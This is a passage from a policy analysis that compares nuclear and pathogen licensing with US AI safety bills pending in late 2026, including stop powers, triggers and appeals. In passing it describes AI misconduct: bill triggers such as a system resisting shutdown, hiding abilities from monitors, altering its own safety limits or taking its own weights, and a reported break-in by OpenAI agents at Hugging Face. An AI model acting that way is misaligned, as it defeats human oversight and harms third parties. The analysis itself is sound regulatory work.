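In 1957 Congress required public hearings on construction permits and the publication of safety reports. Congressional staff had also considered splitting the Atomic Energy Commission to separate regulation from promotion, but thought the industry was still too young. During the 1960s the Commission's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. Utilities complained that the Commission was slow, and critics said it was lax. By 1973 its director of regulation was telling Congress that it was time for a split. The 1974 act moved the promotional work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

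The NRC inherited some of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff and attitudes. After Three Mile Island, a commission appointed by President Carter found that the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power survived in key NRC offices.

The split did not protect the NRC from Congress either. By the 1990s utilities were complaining that inspectors demanded more than the rules required. In a study they commissioned in 1994, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. In 1997 GAO made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. The industry's complaint had more influence in the Senate. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach, and two years later the agency introduced the Reactor Oversight Process.

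### Resident inspectors, fees and staff

The NRC gets much of its evidence from resident inspectors, who work full time at a single plant. It began stationing two at every plant after Three Mile Island and still does. A resident can walk into the control room at any hour and notice which repairs keep getting postponed. The NRC has normally moved residents after seven years at most, to stop them from growing too close to the people they inspect. Residents still miss things, such as the months of sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom.

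Resident inspectors are also there when other inspectors cannot come. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, they stayed at their plants while specialists from regional offices missed scheduled inspections. The agency completed 95.9% of the year's routine inspections, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) for January to March. An AI agency would need residents more than the NRC does, because a 12-day training run could end before a visiting team arranged its trip.

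Licensees pay for most of the NRC's work. In 1990 Congress told the agency to recover at least 90% of its budget in fees. An NRC quarterly report shows fee-based funds of $929 million in a 2026 budget of about $1 billion. Applicants pay by the hour for reviews, and license holders also pay annual fees. Since October 2026 the NRC has capped what it charges for many reviews. Congress must still appropriate the money each year, so fees did not protect the agency from the shutdown.

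Fees would be riskier for an AI regulator, because a handful of developers might supply nearly all its income. If a developer paid only while it was training, every stop order would reduce the agency's revenue. Congress could avoid this by charging developers an annual fee whether or not they were training, or by funding the agency from general taxes, as Longstreth and colleagues recommend for more of the NRC's licensing work.

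Staffing may be the NRC's most immediate problem. The agency had more than 4,000 employees in 2010 and expected to use the equivalent of about 2,450 full-time staff in fiscal 2026. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, released in September 2026, put the net loss since July 2024 at about 500 people, mostly through voluntary retirement. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the NRC hired 72 people and lost 357. In the last three of those months, it hired 55 and lost 68, but most of those hires were probably summer interns, about 50 of whom started in that period.

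Some of the losses came from the government's 2025 offer to pay federal employees for several months if they agreed to resign. The NRC's *August Senate EPW Request* (2025), a set of answers to a Senate committee, confirms that the agency made all its employees eligible, with no exception for critical jobs. Another 184 people left the agency between January 20 and the end of July 2025 without taking the offer.

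Congress had tried to help with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a nuclear licensing law that let the NRC hire people directly and pay them more. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had used neither power, although it had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganization and work out which skills the agency lacked. An AI agency would have to compete with much higher private salaries, so it would need to use its pay flexibility from the first day.

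### Laboratories with the same parent as their regulator

The Federal Select Agent Program's parent agencies run some of the laboratories it inspects, a conflict of interest that the NRC does not have. A CDC official who suspended a CDC laboratory would be stopping colleagues' work, perhaps during an outbreak that CDC was supposed to control.

The Department of Agriculture and CDC reduce the conflict of interest by leading inspections of each other's laboratories. In its 2017 audit, GAO accepted that such steps helped, but found that the program had generally taken them only after others raised concerns and had never formally assessed the risks of its structure.

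There is little evidence on whether the exchange works. The program suspended the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, but the Army is not one of its parent agencies. After the 2014 accidents, CDC's director closed the agency's laboratories before the program did. Because the annual reports leave out names, outsiders cannot check whether the program is as strict with its parent agencies' laboratories as with others. If Congress gave an AI agency power over models that the government trained or relied on, publishing the names of developers the agency stopped would be an easy safeguard.

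### The NRC since 2025

The pressure to license reactors faster predates President Trump's second term. The ADVANCE Act passed with overwhelming bipartisan support and required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Since January 2025 the statement has described the agency as "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, went much further. It accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and ordered a wholesale revision of its rules within 18 months. It also called for deadlines on license decisions and for staff cuts outside reactor licensing. By September 2026 the revision covered 47 regulations and 27 rulemakings, according to a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. In it, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the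 senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, questioned whether the agency had assessed the changes' combined effect on safety. They also asked what results would lead the agency to restore a requirement it had dropped.

Executive Order 14215, from February 2025, requires independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which already reviewed those of the cabinet departments. Longstreth and colleagues report that the NRC can no longer release draft text to the public before formally proposing a rule. The order also binds agency staff to the President's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. Their interpretation could decide a case like Davis-Besse, where officials disagreed about whether they had legal grounds for a shutdown.

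In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a reason. The 1974 act allows the President to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and most lawyers had until then read it as forbidding removal for any other reason.

A year later the Supreme Court made such protections very hard to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six justices held that Congress could not shield members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal at will. They reasoned that the commission writes binding rules, investigates companies and enforces statutes, and that the President must control anyone who exercises such executive power. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. It did not rule on the NRC, but the NRC has the same powers.

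A President who disliked a shutdown order could therefore replace commissioners until a majority agreed to lift it. The protection that the Court removed had made political interference slower and more visible, but it was never enough by itself. The commissioners had it in 2001, when the NRC dropped the Davis-Besse order.

The NRC is also inspecting less. In early 2026 it approved changes to the Reactor Oversight Process that it estimates will cut routine inspection hours by 38%. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the agency had already begun having inspectors complete only the minimum number of checks in each inspection procedure in 2025. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports that the staff also recommended cutting security inspection hours by about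 half.

The NRC argues that plants perform well and that some inspections almost never find anything, which is a sensible reason to move inspectors elsewhere. But fewer inspections also produce fewer findings, so a good record under the new program will be weaker evidence of safety than one under the old program. Inspectors are also stretched. In its review of 2025, the NRC gave itself its worst rating, red, for completing routine inspections and for the breadth of its resident inspectors' experience.

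Licensing has improved by the measures the reformers care about. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. One nuclear executive told an NRC conference in 2026 that dealing with the agency now "feels like a partnership". But an inspector may need more distance from a company whose reactor has to be shut down.

The 1974 separation of promotion from regulation is weakening in another way. The Department of Energy, which inherited the promotional work, can authorize test reactors without an NRC license, and in August 2025 it chose 11 projects for a fast-track program. Ponangi and Lutz explain that when such a design later comes to the NRC, the agency must consider only the risks that the department has not already addressed, under Executive Order 14300. The company still needs a commercial license, but the NRC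 would start from the safety review of a department that promotes nuclear power.

### What the 2002 law did to pathogen research

Critics of licensing argue that it damages the work it is meant to make safe. For pathogens, the best-known evidence is a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues. They compared the scientific literature on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the 2002 law and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which first barred restricted persons from handling select agents. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia that is not a select agent.

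After 2002, more scientists published more papers on the select agents that cause Ebola and anthrax, and more institutions worked together. The work did not become concentrated in a few large centers, although many had feared it would. But authors left the field faster than before, unlike those studying *Klebsiella*, which is not a select agent. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, although the rules burdened that work least.

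The number of anthrax papers per million dollars of American research funding fell from about 17 to three, and the number of Ebola papers fell from about 14 to six. Dias and colleagues summarized this as a two- to fivefold loss of efficiency.

The select agent rules probably explain only part of that loss. After the anthrax letters, the National Institutes of Health increased its biodefense spending from about $50 million a year to more than $1.5 billion. Some of the new money went into high-containment buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and a field that grows so quickly usually funds some weaker projects. Comparing the field with the control group cannot separate these effects from those of the rules, because *Klebsiella* research had neither the new rules nor the new money. The number of registered organizations has also fallen by about a fifth since 2015. The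 rules may have led laboratories to leave, or laboratories may only have consolidated their stocks.

The study suggests that a licensing law for AI need not shrink the field if funding continues, but that it can make each result more expensive. The law's scope also matters, because if safety researchers avoided working with licensed developers when vetting took months, the law would slow some of the work it was supposed to encourage.

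### How much regulation adds to the cost of reactors

Nuclear power is the standard example of an industry that regulation made unaffordable. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Soon after, a court required a full environmental review of each license, which added about two years to pending cases. Construction also took longer. At Beaver Valley, for example, Unit 1 received its operating license six years after its construction permit, while Unit 2, which got its permit in 1974, took 13 years.

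In a 1981 study, the energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that the real cost per kilowatt of building American reactors rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, about twice the increase for coal plants. He attributed much of the rise to stricter safety requirements. Coal plants faced the same inflation in wages and materials, so the difference is some evidence that nuclear rules raised costs, although coal plants also had to meet new pollution rules.

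Later work found large costs with causes other than regulation. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT broke reactor costs down by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation could still explain some of the soft costs, since extra inspections and late design changes take up supervisors' time, so the study does not set an upper limit on regulation's share of the costs.

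Utilities also had commercial reasons to stop building. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, financing became difficult, and orders for new reactors had largely stopped before Three Mile Island. Plans for a second wave of reactors collapsed after 2010, when cheap natural gas made them uncompetitive. South Korea, which also has a nuclear regulator, repeatedly built similar reactors and reported falling costs, although the data came from its state-owned utility.

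Requirements that change during construction seem to do more damage than strict ones. At Vogtle 3 and 4, the builders found they needed 180 small design changes and had to take each through the NRC's amendment process, because the combined license had fixed the design in advance. Some of the rules that companies complain about most cost them little. In 2026 the NRC proposed replacing its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and estimated that the change would save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year.

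Nobody has convincingly shown how much of nuclear costs comes from regulation. But the evidence does support giving a developer fixed rules before it starts a training run, and changing them partway through only if new evidence points to a serious danger.

### Whether licensing would entrench the largest AI firms

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics applied the idea to AI soon after Altman endorsed licensing in 2023. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, accused large technology companies of exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that would burden open-source rivals. A license requires security staff, lawyers and testing, and much of this expense is the same for a small company as for a large one. Established developers would also help write the standards, and the agency would judge newcomers against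 practices it already knew.

The NRC wrote its rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water, the kind the big manufacturers sold. At a 2016 Senate hearing, Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force said that applying those rules to newer designs was like testing an electric car against the specifications for catalytic converters. The NRC did not finish a licensing route suited to the newer designs until March 2026. An AI agency whose tests assumed today's training methods could similarly hold back a company with a safer method.

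Fees are a weaker objection at the frontier. The NRC charges most applicants about $300 an hour, and developers of advanced reactors about half that. At the full rate, a review that took 10,000 staff hours would cost $3 million. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the 12-day run on 100,000 chips costs about $86 million, so the fee would add about 3.5%. Leaving the same chips idle for a month while the agency decided would cost $216 million. Delay is therefore the main barrier, particularly for a newcomer with one cluster and no products to sell in the meantime. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, was running a cluster of 100,000 chips the following year. An 18-month review like TerraPower's would have delayed xAI by more time than it took to reach the frontier.

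Congress could limit the damage with a high threshold, lower fees for new entrants and firm deadlines for the agency. The threshold would have to rise as computing gets cheaper. Longstreth and colleagues warn that understaffed agencies tend to get around short deadlines by delaying the official start of the review. The statute would also have to specify whether a training run could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Automatic approval would give developers a reason to submit applications too complicated to review in time.

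### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Congress could put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which already has relevant staff. Its export control office sent the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. A single secretary can also act faster than a commission that has to vote.

But the Commerce Department's statutory duty is to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce, and it promotes exports of American AI. An official who halted a training run would work for a secretary whose job includes helping that developer sell abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict. Commerce has also already mixed licensing with bargaining. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses.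 A developer under a stop order might hope for a similar deal.

Before *Slaughter*, the obvious remedy was an independent commission. Congress can still create one, which would separate safety regulation from promotion of the industry, but the President could probably fire its members at will. In *Slaughter*, the justices cited the Commerce Department as an agency that Congress plainly could not take out of the President's control.

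If the regulator does go to Commerce, Congress can still separate safety regulation from export promotion within the department. It could create an office whose only duty is safety, give it its own budget, and bar officials who promote exports from taking part in its decisions. It could also require the office's career experts to publish a finding before anyone imposed or lifted a stop, withholding only what would help an attacker. The secretary could overrule them and let the developer restart, but would have to do so publicly and give reasons that a court could review.

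## What the AI bills before Congress take from these models

The AI bills before Congress in December 2026 draw more on the NRC's emergency orders than on its licensing. Most would let the government block a model that has become dangerous, but none would make it illegal to start a training run without permission. Two proposals would still give the government some power over training. The original FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model's development in an emergency, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let it limit how quickly developers make their models more capable.

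### Earlier bills to control release

In December 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Maggie Hassan and Angus King introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before a developer released a frontier model, the office would have reviewed its safeguards against use in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

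Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework called for licensing, introduced a bill in September 2025. It would keep an advanced system off the market until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the testing program. Under the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the program would also give Congress test data to base later rules on.

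Both bills attached their review to release. A developer could have trained a dangerous model and kept the weights without anyone's approval.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, would give a stop power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A company would have to comply only if it runs a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a developer that has trained a powerful first model but sold nothing, although the Secretary could change the definition by rule.

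The bill covers systems whose development used computing that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. At $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 14 days on the 100,000 Blackwell chips in the earlier examples, or roughly 1.2 × 10^26 operations. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum will buy more operations, so the threshold in operations will rise without anyone revising the bill.

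The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
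- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

An incident doesn't count if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during other structured testing. Three of the four kinds of incident require no injury, so the Secretary could act before anyone is hurt, but only after an incident has happened. The NRC, by contrast, shut five reactors in 1979 because new calculations showed that an earthquake might break their pipes. Under this bill, a test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen would not be enough, and neither would a foreign government's theft of the model's weights.

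The Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident. It can require the company to cut off particular users, stop the model from answering requests, or shut it down entirely. The company must then preserve the weights and the system's records, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. The government must verify compliance through an inspection or audit. The Secretary must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and may require companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version. This partly addresses the problem at Lac-Mégantic, where shutting off an engine caused the disaster. But the bill has no rule for when an order ends.

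Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. The request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The court would be the first body independent of the Secretary to review the evidence, whereas an NRC licensee can take its case to a licensing board before going to court.

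Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Renting 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each costs $7.2 million a day, so the penalty is large even by the industry's standards. But a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose off switch failed because of a software bug might pay nothing.

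### Whether the Kill Switch Act reaches training

The Kill Switch Act does not mention training, and the actions it lists all concern a model in use. A government lawyer could point out that the list is not complete, because the bill says an order "may include" those actions. The bill also mentions reducing the computing power allocated to a system. But a company's next model earns no revenue while in training and would not have caused the incident. Courts also expect clear authorization for a power this large. The bill could probably force a company to stop running a model, but not to pause the training of its successor. It also does not expressly prevent the company from training the preserved weights further.

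The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems that arose when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The bill's text fits neither case well. OpenAI was testing its agents, so it could argue that the structured testing exception applied, although the government could answer that a break-in at another company is no longer a controlled test. In the Anthropic dispute, officials were worried about what users might do with the model, and no publicly known event matches any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

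The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that companies could deploy their systems faster if they were able to shut them down. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, supported the bill as a first step but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

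### The FRONTIER Act's power over development

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because it covers "development," this is the clearest power over training in any of the bills.

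The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading its developer's or user's control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the harm could still be some way off. A checkpoint that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might qualify even if nobody was planning an attack. But a judge might well require something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

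The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which binds the developer on receipt. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can replace it with a final order based on a written finding. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Under these limits, the government would have had to renew a final order at least eight times to keep Peach Bottom Unit 2 shut for as long as the NRC did.

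Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. This improves on the Peach Bottom order, which the NRC issued without criteria for a restart. The developer can demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

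Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order under the July text covers any model that someone makes by modifying the original's weights. It also covers any model trained after the order in substantial part on the original's outputs. So a developer could not resume from a checkpoint under a new name or train a smaller model to copy the halted one. The order also binds anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer, which could include the owner of a rented data center.

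The Secretary's power to stop a model's first training run is less certain. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone uses or makes available in commerce, so a developer could argue that an unfinished model does not qualify. The government could answer that the bill counts a company as a developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and that a power over development would achieve much less if it began only after training ended.

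Even if the government won that argument, it might have to wait until the run had passed the threshold. The 12-day run on 100,000 Blackwell chips reaches 10^26 operations only as it ends, so the Secretary might never be able to interrupt it. Congress could close this gap by also covering any run that a developer plans to take above the threshold. Under the July text, officials can raise the threshold by rule but not lower it.

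### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out of the nuclear model

The July bill licenses the auditors instead of the developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor with a federal license. If the auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers can also receive emergency orders, but the bill does not require them to hire a licensed auditor, so the Secretary is less likely to learn of a danger in time.

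The auditors would also apply a looser standard than the NRC does. They would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the NRC's adequate protection standard excludes both cost and the need for electricity. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very useful model could pass with a level of risk at which a less useful one would fail. The emergency power does not involve weighing benefits against risk in this way.

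The table compares the two July bills with an NRC order.

| | NRC order | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Licensees and others under the NRC's jurisdiction | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a covered system they offer to others | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Needs approval in advance | Building and running a reactor | Nothing | Nothing, though auditors need a license |
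| Trigger | A violation, a hazard or other sufficient facts | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who orders | The NRC | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce |
| First challenge | A licensing board | The same Secretary | An expedited hearing |
| Court | A federal court of appeals | The D.C. Circuit | The federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
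| Highest fine for defiance | Set per violation, with loss of the license also possible | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| Restart | When the NRC is satisfied | No rule | When the stated conditions are met or the order lapses |

The second row explains much of the difference in triggers. Because a reactor needs a license, the NRC can attach conditions to the license and act when a company misses a test or a repair deadline. A frontier developer without a license has no such conditions to break. The July FRONTIER Act would fine developers for breaking its reporting and audit rules, but the Secretary could not halt a model's development for those violations alone.

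If Congress passed both July bills unchanged, they would also conflict. According to Trahan's office, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide whether the Secretary of Homeland Security could still use the Kill Switch Act.

### The dispute over state laws and the revised bill

The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Office of Rep. Obernolte reported that Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, welcomed uniform safety standards in place of a patchwork of fifty state laws. Nuclear law goes further by barring states from regulating the radiation safety of reactors at all.

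Critics had already attacked this feature in the bill's predecessor, a longer discussion draft from June. They called that draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" that blocked responsible state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research group, said the draft's transparency and incident-reporting requirements were similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

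Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version does not override stronger state laws. It still relies on independent auditors and has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's stop power only as a power to block dangerous models, so it is unclear whether the new version keeps the July bill's power over development.

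### The MONITOR Act: a license to release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. In a news release carried by the Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. He had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He wanted the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies.

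The MONITOR Act comes closest to the nuclear license. A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would evaluate the model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Act would at least give developers a statute to rely on instead of the unpublished framework.

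In nuclear terms, the bill requires an operating license but no construction permit. The company could finish training before it needed permission, so the bill would not cover the thefts and internal uses that Anderljung and colleagues warned about. A developer that expected a refusal would still have less reason to pay for the training run, but the risk of refusal would not deter a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research.

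### The SAFE AI Act: inspectors and limits on growth

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are still drafting the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on November 19, 2026, and then a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at reactors. The evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

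Testing before internal use closes one of the gaps in the MONITOR Act, because a company could not quietly use a finished model for its own research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

The draft's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

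These limits resemble a reactor's technical specifications, because they would bind the company before anything went wrong. A limit on inputs could cap training compute, which is easy to measure during a run. A limit on capabilities would be harder to enforce, because a developer cannot know in advance how much a run will improve its model.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the center track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would help show whether limits on that development were needed, but it would not impose any.

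The SAFE draft would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described this as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That description clearly fits a finished model, but it leaves open whether the Secretary could also halt a training run.

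Most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. If Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress holds, the compute needed to reach a given ability would fall by almost 80% in that time. The agency would need some of those months to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten the risky period by requiring developers to report planned runs from the start, so that the Secretary would at least know about runs that might need to be halted.

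Among the sponsors, Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, while Maloy emphasizes clear rules for companies and says the bill would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer was still asking experts for comments when the outline came out.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Politico obtained the confidential text and published it on October 16, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes that report, says the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's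 controls. Independent evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The draft is therefore closer to workplace safety law, under which only a court can order dangerous work to stop, than to nuclear or pathogen law.

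After the June directive, Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved first. But the draft also requires the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that it does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Hashim reports other objections to the draft. Evaluators would not need a license, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override some state laws, including any that let a state suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a frontier model's development. Hashim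 found the draft better than the July FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and automated AI research.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was not precise enough. Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 20, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would revise the draft.

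### Which proposals could halt training

| Bill or draft | What the government could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Review Office bill | Release | Died in January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Release | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Use of a model after an incident | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Development, release and internal use | Introduced in the House in July 2026, since revised |
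| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous models, with its reach over training unclear | Proposed by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Introduced in the Senate on December 3, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Release and internal use, with limits on growth in capabilities and an emergency power | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use, by court order | Under revision by the company |

An emergency power also needs someone who can recognize the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says that recent federal and Californian proposals assume someone can. It says lawmakers should establish what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The criticism applies less to the July FRONTIER Act, which sets numerical thresholds and names the official in charge. But no accepted test can show that a model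 is likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposed federal framework. Its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. The NRC had decades to develop its inspection methods, while the SAFE draft allows 18 months. OpenAI's position has moved back towards regulation since Altman urged senators to take a hands-off approach in May 2025. Hashim and colleagues report that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have called for standards to ensure that people remain in control.

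Congress has moved slowly by comparison. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also hoped to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed only the bill's referral to two House committees.

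*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. By December, Hashim and colleagues considered three frontier AI bills serious contenders, and this draft was not among them.

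The bills now before Congress will expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Of the three main proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. President Trump could veto any of them.

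## Applying the two models to a training run

In the following example, the developer, its license and its test scores are imaginary, but the rules are adapted from real ones for reactors and pathogens.

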